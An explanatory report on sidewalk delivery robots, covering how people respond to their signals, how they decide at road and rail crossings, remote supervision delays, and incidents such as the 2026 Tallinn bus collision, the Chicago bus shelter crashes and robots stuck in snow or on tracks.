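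Cheon and Shin noticed that the robots honked only at people and stayed silent when a banner, a box, a dog or another delivery robot blocked the way. The horn was therefore a fairly reliable sign that the robot had detected a person, but someone hearing it for the first time couldn't know that and might look around for a car.

The spoken phrase seems to have helped the robots get through, but the study can't show how much. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, give no count of how often people moved after hearing the phrase, and had no silent robots for comparison. People in English towns made way for robots without being asked. The phrase explains why the robot is there and what people should do, but not which side it will take, so someone who steps aside still has to guess.

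### Whether people do what a robot asks

Experiments can vary how a robot words its requests, though usually only on a screen. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) had 335 online participants read a text that led them to expect either a submissive or an assertive robot. The participants then saw a humanoid delivery robot at an elevator too small to share. It asked for priority with either a polite appeal or a command, then either went first or waited for the next ride.

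People accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went in first. It was most successful at getting priority when people expected an assertive robot and it asked politely before going first. Most people expect service robots to be submissive, so a robot that claims priority on the street is likely to meet more resistance. The Seoul phrase is between an appeal and a command.

In *Vid2Real*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues tested how a robot should make a request, using a video study with 385 people. Speech made people more likely to comply than body language did, and combining the two gave no further gain. Participants who thought the robot more socially intelligent were also more likely to comply.

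Both studies measured what people said they would do. More compliance with a robot's requests is also not always safer. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, cite earlier findings that people trust household robots too much, even when the robots behave faultily. A polite request could persuade someone to step off the curb without checking for traffic, and a wheelchair user may have no room to move aside. A robot that gets no response after asking once should probably back off instead of asking again.

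### Eyes, heads and names

Faces are useful partly because people already use gaze to predict movement. In a busy student building, Hart and colleagues had two researchers walk toward strangers and sometimes look away from the side they meant to take. Collisions, near-collisions and last-moment shifts happened in 49% of encounters when the researchers looked away, compared with 30% when they looked where they were going.

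A robot's head can point at only one thing at a time, however. The robot in Hart's hallway looked toward the lane it was about to take. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared that kind of gaze with looking at the nearest person, using 36 people in a real hallway and 233 online. People generally preferred the robot to look at the person when their paths crossed. But someone who has learned that a robot looks where it is going could think that a robot looking at them is heading straight for them.

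Eyes can also make a robot seem more aware than it is. Hart's animated head did not affect what the robot could see. A face on a flat screen may seem to look at everyone in front of it (the Mona Lisa effect), so several people in a crowd might each think the robot had noticed them. Eyes can also mislead by suggesting that a robot sees only forward, when many have cameras on every side.

People may see expressive robots as warmer and more competent. Schneider and colleagues showed 100 people videos of either Starship's robot or Dax, which has a moving head and animated eyes, and people rated Dax higher on both. The videos differed in more than expression, though. When someone got in the way, Dax shook its head, while the Starship robot swerved and sped past. Viewers also worried more about the data Dax might collect, and its head has a visible camera. Starship's robot has many cameras too,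 so its plainer design may have led people to worry too little.

People can credit a robot with understanding even if it has no face. In Sydney, a researcher was listening over a video call when Yu's robot got advice. When the robot then drove on, some passers-by exclaimed, "Oh, it understands!"

Names are weaker evidence of what people expect from robots. Serve told Axios that each of its robots has a name and "even personality", and that people regularly ask it to name one after a loved one. Those requests show affection, but people can be fond of a machine without expecting it to look out for them.

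The case for friendly designs is that people treat the robots more kindly. One person who helped the Sydney robot "felt bad for it", and another compared the encounter to meeting a puppy. Eyes can also be informative if they show what the sensors have picked up. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) describes screen eyes that reflect whatever the robot is attending to. In a test, 33 people supervising a robot that picked up and placed objects noticed its mistakes earlier with the reflections than without, although nobody had explained the eyes to them. A pedestrian has less time and less reason to watch a robot's eyes, but the same principle applies, so the eyes should turn to a person only when the software has detected one.

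Han and colleagues interviewed people with mobility disabilities, two of whom asked for a sign that the robot had detected their wheelchair or noticed that they were moving more slowly than others. Such a sign is only useful if it stays off when detection fails.

None of these experiments tested the most worrying possibility, that people take more risks in front of a robot because it seems to be looking at them. An operator could test this by covering the eyes on half its fleet and comparing how often the robots in each half brake hard for someone who steps in front of them.

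## Crossing roads, bicycle lanes and railway tracks

When a delivery robot on a sidewalk cannot determine what to do, it can stop, and usually the worst result is that it blocks someone's way. If it stops in the middle of a road, it is in front of vehicles that need tens of meters to brake, so it has to determine whether it can cross before it leaves the curb. Riigikogu's *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus* (2017), the act in which Estonia's parliament set traffic rules for delivery robots, requires the robot or its driver to assess a crossing beforehand and make sure that the robot can finish it without stopping on the roadway.

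### Deciding at the curb

At a junction with signals, the camera image may include lamps for pedestrians, several lanes of cars, buses and trams, so the software has to find the right one. A common method in self-driving software is to store each signal's position in the map, calculate where it should appear in the image, and have a trained model label that small patch as red, green or unreadable. The software compares several images in a row so that one bad image doesn't determine the result. The method depends on knowing exactly which way the robot is facing. At 20 m, an error of one degree shifts the patch sideways by about 35 cm, which can be enough to bring in a neighboring lamp.

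A green signal doesn't stop cars that are turning or running a red light, so the robot also has to watch the traffic. Where there are no signals, it needs a gap in traffic longer than its crossing time. That time is the road's width plus the robot's length, divided by the robot's speed. The table assumes a robot 0.7 m long that moves at 1.8 m/s across 11-foot lanes, takes one second to start and keeps two seconds in reserve.

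| Road | Gap needed | Distance a car covers in that time at 30 mph | At 45 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes | 7.1 s | 95 m | 143 m |
| Four lanes | 10.8 s | 145 m | 218 m |

A delivery robot's cameras sit lower than an adult's eyes, and one parked van can hide all the oncoming traffic. If the robot cannot see far enough along the road, it cannot tell whether the road is clear. The cautious choice is to assume that it isn't, which on a busy street means waiting a long time or asking for help.

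Under the 2017 act, a driver at a crosswalk without signals must give way to a person but not to a robot, unless the driver is turning into the road that the robot is crossing. A driver who sees something low at the curb after dark therefore has to work out whether it is a robot before knowing who should go first.

A driver who doesn't notice a robot can hit it even when the robot has the right of way. In 2021 a car hit a Starship robot at the University of Kentucky, although the robot seemed to have the right of way, according to techyes' *Starship delivery robot kentucky car accident*, a copy of a Verge article. The robot got back to the sidewalk with damaged wheels.

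Robots can also stall partway across a road. Such TV's *Move, slowpoke! Estonian delivery robot gets a KICK from pedestrian at crosswalk*, an undated and rather weak source, describes one that stopped halfway across a two-lane road in Tallinn. Most drivers waited politely, but a pedestrian kicked it. Earlier sections described passers-by who pressed crossing buttons for robots and freed stuck ones, but people who help a robot in the roadway take a risk for a company they don't work for.

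### Handing the decision to a person

Some robots ask a remote supervisor to decide, either at every crossing or only when the software is unsure. The robot waits at the curb and sends video, the supervisor looks at the signal and the traffic, and the approval travels back. By the time the robot moves, the picture behind the decision is out of date. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to decide, the delays add up like this:

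| Delay each way | Age of the picture when the robot starts | Distance a 30 mph car has moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 1.7 s | 23 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 34 m |
| 1 s | 3.5 s | 47 m |

On a slow link, the gap in traffic may have closed or the walk signal may have ended by the time an approval to cross reaches the robot. Operators can make each approval expire after a second or two and let the robot refuse if its own sensors detect an approaching vehicle. The robot also has to be able to finish crossing without a connection, because stopping when the link drops is sensible on a sidewalk but leaves the robot in traffic halfway across a road.

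A supervisor watching the robot cross may not be able to stop it in time. The supervisor might see it roll into a lane where it shouldn't be and order it to stop. With a half-second delay each way, the order takes effect 2.5 seconds later. By then, a robot moving at 1.8 m/s has travelled 4.5 m, which is more than the width of the lane.

On December 27, 2024, a Serve robot and a Waymo robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, collided at low speed at an intersection in West Hollywood while a Serve supervisor was overseeing the robot remotely. AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*, which relies on one TechCrunch story about a video, describes the robot moving into the turning lane as the robotaxi approached, and names only Serve as a harmed party. What Serve should have changed depends largely on whether the supervisor steered the robot into the lane, approved the crossing or couldn't intervene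 in time.

People make mistakes at junctions even when they have full control. On July 23, 2026, a remote driver for the company Bliq was steering a taxi through Tallinn from Jüri, about 15 km away. The driver stopped at a red light and then proceeded, and the taxi collided with a car travelling in a bus lane. Other traffic had blocked the car driver's view of the taxi. Nobody was hurt. Bliq said its systems had worked normally and blamed human error, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. A remote supervisor approving a robot's crossing sees less than this driver did, because the robot's cameras are lower.

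If a robot crosses 12 roads an hour and a supervisor takes 20 seconds to approve each crossing, the robot uses four minutes of the supervisor's time every hour. One supervisor could in theory serve 15 robots, but only without breaks and if requests never overlapped. With seven or eight robots, the supervisor is busy about half the time, so roughly half of the requests have to wait while a robot stands near the curb ramp.

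### The red light in Tallinn

The Tallinn bus collision hurt more people than any of the other cases. At about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, the Starship robot approached the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets from Tehnika Street and entered the crossing against a red light. The municipal company Tallinn Transport said in Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot coming. The driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell.

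A camera on a bus recorded the bus hitting a delivery robot and pushing it across the roadway, according to *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026).

Tallinn Transport reported that "up to nine" people were injured. Later accounts dropped the "up to". Kaper gives nine, and Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, gives at least nine. Tallinn Transport's figure is better because the company runs the buses. The Machine Record classes the case as a minor injury.

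Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, blamed the darkness, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light, and two sets of signals that lined up from the robot's position. These were the pedestrian and vehicle signals according to the Machine Record, but the bus and vehicle signals according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kaper's article. In either case, the camera may have captured a sharp image of a light meant for other road users, which a check for glare or blur would not catch.

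Darkness alone is a poor explanation, because Starship has worked for years in Tallinn, where it is dark by late afternoon all winter. But clocks in Estonia had gone back an hour the day before, so robots on the same evening schedule reached the junction in different light. At 6 p.m. on the previous Friday the sun had only just set, while at 6 p.m. on the Monday it had been down for more than an hour. This may be a coincidence, which Starship could check by comparing the robots' signal readings at that junction on the two days.

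IT之家 also reports Aaviksoo as saying that the robot's light sensor failed to work properly and that the company would fix this. The remark had been translated at least once, and he may have meant only that the software misread the light. During its investigation, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction. This kept them away from the advertisement and the confusing signals, but it would not fix a faulty sensor, which the robot would carry to other crossings.

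The company's explanation also doesn't cover why the robot didn't wait for the bus. A pedestrian who misreads a light will usually still notice a bus that isn't slowing down. The robot either failed to detect the bus or relied on it to stop, which may be reasonable for software that has classified the light as green. A simple check would guard against both misread lights and drivers who run red lights. The robot would measure an approaching vehicle's speed and distance, calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake to stop in time, and wait if the vehicle wasn't already slowing.

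### Whether the robot left the scene

Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, for Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, that the robot drove away before police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a Tallinn Transport official said. Tallinn Transport added that leaving without meeting a road user's legal obligations may be an offence. BRF's *Estland*, a German-language report from the news agency dpa, also says that the robot left, after being flung across the road, and Wilkins writes that it reportedly continued its delivery.

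Starship denies that the robot fled. The company says telemetry, the position and status data that a robot sends back, shows that it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. In the Chinese report, Aaviksoo puts the stay at about ten minutes and says the robot contacted the support team and was moved off the road.

Most of this is consistent, since a robot could wait beside the road for ten minutes and still be gone when the police came. It is unclear whether anyone at Starship knew that passengers were hurt, or whether someone directed the robot to leave.

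Under the 2017 act, the driver or operator must make sure after a crash that the robot stops and poses no further danger. If the driver can directly tell from the robot's camera that someone is injured, the driver or operator must also notify the emergency center and follow its instructions. In Tallinn, the injured people were inside a bus, where a low robot's camera may not show them. Read literally, the reporting duty might not have applied to them, although anyone who learns that a bus has hit their robot has good reason to ask about its passengers.

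The act also requires the operator to keep records of the robot's position and speed, timed to the second, and of which movements a person commanded and which the robot made alone. The operator must keep these records for six months and hand them over if the police or a court ask. For this collision, the six months end in late April 2027. Andrei Novikov, a board member of Tallinn Transport, said the day after the crash that police must establish what happened. In late November, The Machine Record still had no document on the case from a regulator or court, and no police finding appears to be public.

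### Hurting people who are nowhere near the robot

The nine passengers were hurt because the driver tried to avoid the robot. None of them had interacted with it, and some may never have seen it.

A standing passenger who isn't holding on tips over when the bus brakes harder than *g* × *d*/*h*. Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), *h* is the height of the body's center of mass, and *d* is the distance from that point forward to the toes. With *h* at 1 m and *d* at 12 cm, the limit is about 1.2 m/s². A quick step or a handrail raises it considerably, but a bus in an emergency stop can brake at about 5 m/s², four times as hard. For a bus traveling at an assumed 40 km/h (25 mph), with a driver who takes one second to react, there are three outcomes:

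| Distance to the bus when the robot enters the road | Result |
| --- | --- |
| More than about 62 m | The bus can stop gently |
| About 24 to 62 m | The bus misses the robot, but standing passengers may fall |
| Less than about 24 m | The bus hits the robot, and standing passengers may fall |

A robot that checks only whether a vehicle would hit it will accept any gap above 24 m. To protect the people on board the vehicle, it would need a gap of 62 m, or about 5.6 seconds at that speed. Like the near misses on sidewalks, cases in the middle row would leave little trace in an operator's records.

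Bus drivers are right to brake when they are unsure what is in front of them. A low shape moving out from a dark curb could be a child, and the driver has about a second to decide. Bus companies could tell drivers not to brake hard for delivery robots, since an injured passenger is worse than a damaged 38 kg machine, but drivers can only follow that instruction if they are sure the object is a robot. Robots should therefore be designed and operated so that drivers can recognize them in time.

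An earlier collision in the same city injured nobody. In April 2020, a robot struck the right wheel of a route 24 bus that was turning from Akadeemia Road onto Teaduspargi Street, in the Mustamäe district. Buses turn slowly, so even a hard stop is short. The robot was also beside the bus, so the driver may not have seen it or had any reason to brake.

The rear wheels may also have been involved, since they cut inside the path of the front ones. If a bus has 6 m between its axles and its front axle follows a curve of 10 m radius, its rear wheels run about 2 m further in, because √(10² − 6²) = 8. If the bus was turning right, a robot that had allowed for the front of the bus could still have collided with a rear wheel. The 2017 act would also have required a turning driver to give way if the robot was already crossing the road the bus was entering. A count of collisions would record each of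 the two Tallinn events as one bus and one robot, although the number of people injured differed by up to nine.

### Cyclists

A cyclist has less protection than a bus passenger and can fall without touching a robot, by swerving, braking the front wheel too hard or clipping a curb. At 15 mph, a cyclist who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. If a robot rolls off the curb 10 m ahead, the cyclist can avoid it only by steering around it, possibly into a lane of cars.

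A cyclist riding at 15 mph behind a robot in a bicycle lane gains on it at 11 mph if the robot is moving at 4 mph, but at only 4 mph if it is moving at 11 mph. The faster robot is therefore easier to share a bicycle lane with, although it would be more dangerous on a sidewalk. Robots that only cross the lane should do so without stopping. A robot 0.7 m long moving at 1.8 m/s clears a lane 1.5 m wide in about 1.2 seconds, but it blocks cyclists if it stops there to wait for a gap in the car traffic.

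The best-known injury, a Los Angeles cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, is still poorly documented. The OECD summary links it to the spread of Serve and Coco robots but does not specify which company's robot was involved, or whether the cyclist hit it or fell while avoiding it. Broken collarbones are common in any fall from a bicycle, so the injury doesn't show which happened. The difference matters because braking earlier might help when a robot is about to hit a cyclist, but not when it is already standing in the lane.

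A New Jersey cyclist's claim against Uber and a robot company could produce better evidence if it reaches court, because a judge, unlike an incident monitor, can order the companies to hand over video and logs.

Operators could also record the swerves and sudden stops that researchers at Northern Arizona University had to pick out of video by hand. The robot's software could save a clip whenever a nearby cyclist or driver brakes or turns sharply, even if nothing touches the robot.

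### Railway tracks

A loaded freight train may need more than a mile to stop. In March 2022, a freight train in Oregon ran over a Starship robot that had reportedly become stranded at a railroad crossing, according to an AI Incident Database entry based on a single report.

Speed was probably not the problem. US rules generally require the lights or gates at an automatic crossing to start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. A robot moving at 1.8 m/s takes a little over six seconds to go from 4.6 m (15 feet) before a single track to the same distance past it. Even if the lights came on just as it set off, it would be clear well before the train arrived.

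Getting stuck is far more dangerous. "Stranded" could describe a wheel caught in the gap beside the rail, a flat battery, or software that stopped for an obstacle and couldn't find a way on. Larger wheels or a better angle of approach would help with the gap, and a battery check before the crossing would help prevent power loss. The software needs a rule that a robot stopped on the tracks must always drive off them, forward or back, before it does anything else. Twenty seconds is barely enough for a remote supervisor to notice an alert and look at the video, and a worker sent to lift the robot off would take many minutes.

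Railroads in the United States post an emergency telephone number at public crossings so that anyone can report a blocked track. Operators that map their routes in advance could store the number for each crossing and have the supervisor call it before trying anything else. They should also consider that a passer-by who would free a robot from a crack in the sidewalk may well try to do the same on a railroad track, where it is dangerous.

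### Software, supervisors and detours

Operators can let the software decide when to cross, have a person approve each crossing, or route robots around places where the software or the person is likely to fail. Each method has already had a collision or a warning.

| Method | Where it helps | How it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | No waiting and no delay on the link | Repeats the same mistake wherever conditions are similar | Starship in Tallinn, 2026 |
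| Human approval each time | Odd layouts, roadworks, police directing traffic | Old pictures, hurried decisions, restricted view | Serve robot and Waymo car, 2024 |
| Avoiding difficult junctions | Removes a known danger completely | Only works once somebody knows the junction is difficult | Starship's rerouting after the crash |

Rare errors add up in a large fleet. If each of Starship's 10 million deliveries involved four road crossings, including the return trip, and the software misread one signal in a million, robots would have entered the road at the wrong time about 40 times. Most of those errors would go unnoticed because no vehicle was close.

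If a supervisor catches nine of every ten misreadings, the error rate falls from one in a million to one in ten million. That calculation assumes the robot and the supervisor fail independently, and at the Tallinn junction they might not have. A supervisor looking at the same image, with the same advertisement behind the same lamp, could easily make the same mistake. A second camera angle would make the human check more independent, as would signal data sent directly from the traffic controller, which some modern signals can provide.

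Detours also carry risk. Crossing three ordinary roads to avoid one difficult junction is safer only if the junction is more than three times as dangerous as each of those crossings. Starship's rerouting very likely reduced the risk, since a signal had just been misread at the junction it avoided, but a permit that bans robots from every busy crossing might not reduce it.

Operators can find many of the difficult junctions before anyone falls. A robot standing at the curb can record how its software reads the signals over several full cycles, by day and after dark, and people can compare those readings with the video. If the two disagree, the junction stays closed to robots until someone has worked out why. The test needs repeating when a new illuminated sign goes up nearby, which the road owner is more likely than the operator to know about in advance. Under Estonia's 2017 act, road owners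 can restrict robots temporarily or permanently, and must publish the restrictions in a form that operators' software can read. Tallinn could therefore close a junction to every company's robots at once, whereas Starship's rerouting covers only its own robots.

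## Glass, snow, police tape and robots that get stuck

Sidewalks produce many edge cases, which are situations that developers have not modeled. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says in GRASP Lab's article that "millions of things" can and will go wrong. Serve co-founder MJ Burk Chun told a conference covered by Fortune (2025) that one of the company's robots froze in front of a pet baby goat in Los Angeles. Freezing was reasonable there, but glass is more dangerous because a robot that fails to detect it keeps driving.

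### Two broken bus shelters

On Sunday, March 22, 2026, a Serve robot named Nasir hit a bus shelter at Grand and Racine avenues in Chicago's West Town. Security footage shows it rolling into the side panel, which shattered over the robot and the sidewalk. The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters* reports that, according to witnesses, the robot was halfway across the shelter when it suddenly veered. FOX 5 DC's *Viral videos show Chicago delivery robots after shattering glass* describes a video in which it then moved back and forth among the fragments before stopping. After a collision, a robot should stay still until a person has checked the video, because it could otherwise spread broken glass or hit someone who has come to help.

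A Coco robot broke the glass in a shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street at about 8:30 a.m. that Tuesday. *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (Jordan, 2026) dates this crash to Monday, but Coco confirmed the Tuesday date. Nobody was hurt in either crash. Both companies agreed to pay for repairs, and both shelters had new glass by mid-morning on Wednesday.

Three weeks later, an advertisement on the West Town shelter joked that the robot had taken "breaking into this market" too literally and that "Nasir is sorry", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robot 'apologizes' after viral CTA bus stop crash* (2026). Josh Robertson, who started the petition against the robots, wondered what would have happened if someone had been on the other side of the glass. People waiting for a bus have no reason to watch for a robot coming through it.

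### Why the sensors missed the glass

Clear glass reflects only about 4% of a lidar's light at each surface, and because the reflection is mirror-like, most of it misses the sensor unless the beam hits the pane almost squarely. The rest passes through and bounces off whatever is behind the glass, such as a building across the sidewalk. The robot then measures the distance to the building and treats the space in between as free.

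Stereo cameras fail on glass because they work out distance by finding the same detail in two images, and a clean pane has no details to match. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) shows how glass looks to a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance with infrared light. The point on the pane that directly faces the camera appears as a small bright speckle, and the glass around it as empty space.

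Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same time. He compared the company's design to "Swiss cheese" because each layer of protection has holes that another layer usually covers. Suppose each of three sensors misses a pane once in 100 passes. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in a million passes. But if all three rely on light, when one misses a pane, the others often will too. If each of the other two then misses half the time, the robot drives into glass once in 400 passes. More sensors of the same kind would add little protection.

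Kumar suspects the season mattered, because dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter and a rainstorm can wash it clear. It was cloudy and about 35°F at the time of both crashes. The idea fits Serve, whose robots arrived in September and were in their first Chicago spring. It fits Coco less well, because its robots had already been through one spring there with no reported crash like this.

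Coco also said that muted light made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote supervisor then chose to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. The supervisor had evidently seen the posts but mistaken the space between them for a gap. Coco has since given its supervisors more training and told them never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. The rule is sound but relies on every supervisor remembering it, which would be unnecessary if software kept the robots out of mapped shelters.

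### Detecting glass with sound

Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for robots. Sound bounces off glass, so an echo reveals an obstacle even when the cameras detect nothing. Hopkins and colleagues combined one such sensor with a time-of-flight camera on a 280-gram drone, which they carried by hand toward a glass pane. Their software finds the bright speckle, uses the sonar reading to discard anything farther away, and fills the empty area around it with a solid surface.

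| Approach to the pane | Pane detected, with sonar | Pane detected, without sonar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head-on, nothing behind it | 96% | Not reported |
| At 5 degrees, nothing behind it | 83% | Not reported |
| Head-on, objects behind it | 80% | 66% |
| At 5 degrees, objects behind it | 41% | 41% |

The last row matters most for a bus shelter, which usually has a bench, people or traffic behind the glass, and which a robot may approach at an angle. The single sonar sensor pointed straight ahead and no longer helped at an angle of five degrees. Several sensors pointing in different directions might help, and a sidewalk robot can carry them more easily than a tiny drone can. One existing method tested for comparison found the angled pane 97% of the time when nothing was behind it, but about a third of its detections were false, so a robot using it would often brake unnecessarily.

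The drone's ultrasonic sensor reaches 5 m. By the earlier calculation, a robot needs about 2.4 m to stop from 5 mph, so with that range it could stop in time. From 12 mph it needs 9.9 m and would hit the glass. Serve's first change, slowing its robots near bus shelters, is useful because halving the speed from 5 mph to 2.5 mph cuts the stopping distance to about 0.9 m and the energy of a crash by three-quarters.

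In a statement that longform.social reproduced, Serve also said it had improved how its software interprets glass and was updating its next generation of hardware. Starship's 2017 sidewalk robot already had ultrasound.

Software can also help lidar detect glass. *TOPGN* (2024) describes a method that uses the strength of the returning light to detect transparent obstacles, then estimates where the rest of the surface lies. The method can fail with sharp corners, steeply tilted panes and glass seen edge-on. A shelter has corners, and a robot driving alongside it may see a panel edge-on.

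Radar is a less certain backup. *Saranga* (2026) describes an ultrasound system for palm-sized drones. Its test walls were plastic films less than 0.02 mm thick, which radar could not detect. Shelter glass is hundreds of times thicker, so radar may detect it, but an operator would need to test that on real shelters, wet and dry.

### Police tape at Hollywood High School

On September 13, 2022, police were investigating a reported shooting at Hollywood High School in Los Angeles. The report was a hoax, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. At about 10 a.m., a Serve robot that had just finished a delivery reached the yellow police tape. Someone lifted the tape, and the robot drove under it and past a group of officers. William Gude, who runs a police watchdog account, filmed it.

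A person was controlling the robot. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022) reports that Serve required a supervisor to monitor and assist its robots at every intersection, and to take over when a robot couldn't get around an obstacle within 30 seconds. The supervisor paused the robot at the tape, then drove on when bystanders raised the tape and apparently waved the robot through. But Gude told Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene* that the robot kept trying to get around the tape until a cameraman lifted it. Both accounts could be true, since a supervisor moving the robot back and forth to get a better view might have looked to bystanders like an attempt to get past the tape.

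The cameraman had no authority to let anyone in. A pedestrian at the tape would probably have looked for an officer, but the supervisor had only the robot's view and took the raised tape as permission. Serve's procedure already required supervisors to reroute at barrier tape. The company said it would make sure supervisors followed that rule and was working on new protocols. The steps Kashani described were training, a rule for when people try to wave a robot through a barricade, software that recognizes police and reminds the supervisor of the law, and live information from police so that robots could avoid incidents.

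Kashani concluded that people make many mistakes and that robots need to rely more on AI. He said the software alone would have stayed behind the tape. Three and a half years later, Serve's sensors and software missed a glass wall that a person walking past would probably have noticed. Software and supervisors make different mistakes, so each needs a way to stop the other.

Fire crews have had the same trouble. In Jersey City, a robot entered a fire scene while a crew was lowering a ladder, according to 1st Responder News. The crew stopped all movement, returned the ladder to its truck and moved a hose off the sidewalk so the robot could find a way out. The robot's logistics manager said the robot would have recognized a traffic cone and stayed out. If so, firefighters would have to know that and spend time setting out cones.

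Gadget Review's *DoorDash's Delivery Robot Crashed an Active SWAT Scene* suggests linking the robots' no-go areas to 911 dispatch, which would close a street to them without any work by the crew. It also suggests remote kill switches, but a kill switch would have left the Jersey City robot among the hoses. A command to go back the way it came would be more useful.

### Snow and floodwater

Snow can trap a small wheeled robot, and plows often pile it up at the edge of the road, where the robot has to cross. In Tallinn, police officers stopped at a crosswalk for a robot stuck in snow, according to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*. The robot freed itself as one officer got out, and the police held up traffic while it crossed. Operators can't rely on police being there to help.

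Ellis (2024) reports that Starship fitted its robots with winter tires in Finland, but one still had a mishap with a parked car in Helsinki. Even with winter tires, a robot needs more distance to stop on ice. If ice cuts braking to a quarter of the rate assumed earlier, a robot moving at 4 mph needs about 4.1 m to stop instead of 1.7 m. A robot that keeps the same following distance all year will therefore follow too closely when sidewalks are icy.

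Floodwater hides the edge of the curb, and *Saranga* lists water and glass among the materials that depth sensors often struggle with. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robot battles elements in West Hollywood* describes a woman's video of a Coco robot struggling along a flooded street. Coco's website describes the robot as "weather proof". A sealed body may protect the food and electronics, but it doesn't help the robot detect how deep the water is.

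Robotaxis have also had trouble with floods, even with a much larger company behind them. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. A second car was disabled elsewhere in the city. Reducing the fleet means fewer vehicles can get stuck, but keeping all of them out of the water requires pausing the service before the water rises.

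### Who frees a stuck robot

Passers-by often help robots that get stuck. Dobrosovestnova (2025), in *Inconsequential Encounters*, gives the full account of a study she first published in 2022 with Isabel Schwaninger and Astrid Weiss. In December 2021, she watched Starship robots in Tallinn for one to two hours a day over four days, and heavy snow covered the streets on two of them. She also placed three orders, followed the robots to her door, and collected 194 social media posts about the robots.

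She saw people help a robot five times. In three cases it was stuck in snow, and someone cleared the way with a foot or gently pushed it. One person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's path, and another pressed a crossing button. Online, people called the robots cute, and one poster argued that people had a moral duty to help them. Another described a robot that detected him approaching and asked for help in a synthesized voice.

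Other posters objected. One told people not to give "free labor" to the company and to let stuck robots rust. Another wondered whether the voice asking for help belonged to the robot or to a low-wage worker. A third made the practical point that developers need to know about every bottleneck to fix it.

Dobrosovestnova accepts that the help can count as unpaid work, since it adds, however slightly, to a company's income. But she thinks "work" leaves out people's motive, which may be care for the robot or for the people around it, and she doesn't choose between calling it work and calling it care. She is more critical of robots designed to look needy, because a company that uses people's sympathy to get free help is steering them for its own benefit.

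The amount of work is probably small. If one delivery in 100 needed 30 seconds of a stranger's time, Starship's 10 million deliveries would have taken about 830 hours, less than half a year of one full-time job. The posters' other concern seems more serious, because a robot that a stranger frees may report only a short delay, and the company may never learn that its route fails in snow. Operators could record each time a stationary robot moves without its motors turning, which would show where people are pushing it.

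The study is good evidence of how people help stuck robots, but not of how often they do. Dobrosovestnova worked alone without a fixed protocol and decided against counting people's reactions. A third of the posts came from a Facebook page for Starship deliveries, where fans are probably overrepresented. A developer at Starship had suggested where she could find a large fleet. The snow presumably made rescues more frequent than usual.

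People who help a stuck robot can also end up frustrated. At UCLA, Starship robots got stuck at a pile of discarded electric scooters, and bystanders who moved the scooters grew irritated when the robots didn't respond, according to The Star (2022). They reasonably expected the robots to drive on once the path was clear. They would have known they could leave if the robots had shown a light or a short message indicating that a supervisor was on the way.

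### The cluster in Lincoln Park

Robots can also block one another. On August 31, 2026, a runner named Becca Ostien filmed a cluster of Coco robots on a sidewalk in Chicago's Lincoln Park. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute at once. In its full statement, published in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company said that staff cleared the robots within minutes and that it had since fixed the routing and added safeguards, which it didn't specify.

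A detour that is harmless for one robot can fill a sidewalk when ten take it together. Spacing them out is a simple protection. Robots that leave 30 seconds apart and travel at 5 mph are about 67 m apart, and the software can hold back the next one if the last has stopped. A cap on the number of robots on one block would catch routing errors that occur later in the day. Coco's account suggests the fault lay in how the fleet moved as a group, so testing robots one at a time would probably not have revealed it.

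### When stopping causes harm

Kashani said of the robot at the police tape that it "did the right thing; it stopped". Stopping is usually right on an open sidewalk, but a stopped robot still takes up space, which can become more dangerous the longer it stays. It can keep a wheelchair user in the road if it stops on a curb ramp, as Emily Ackerman found in Pittsburgh, and it is in the path of cars if it stops on a crossing.

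In Miami in January 2026, a Coco robot sat on railroad tracks for roughly 15 minutes before a train hit it, according to a witness in Fox Business' *SEE IT*. A nearby courier had contacted Coco to report its location.

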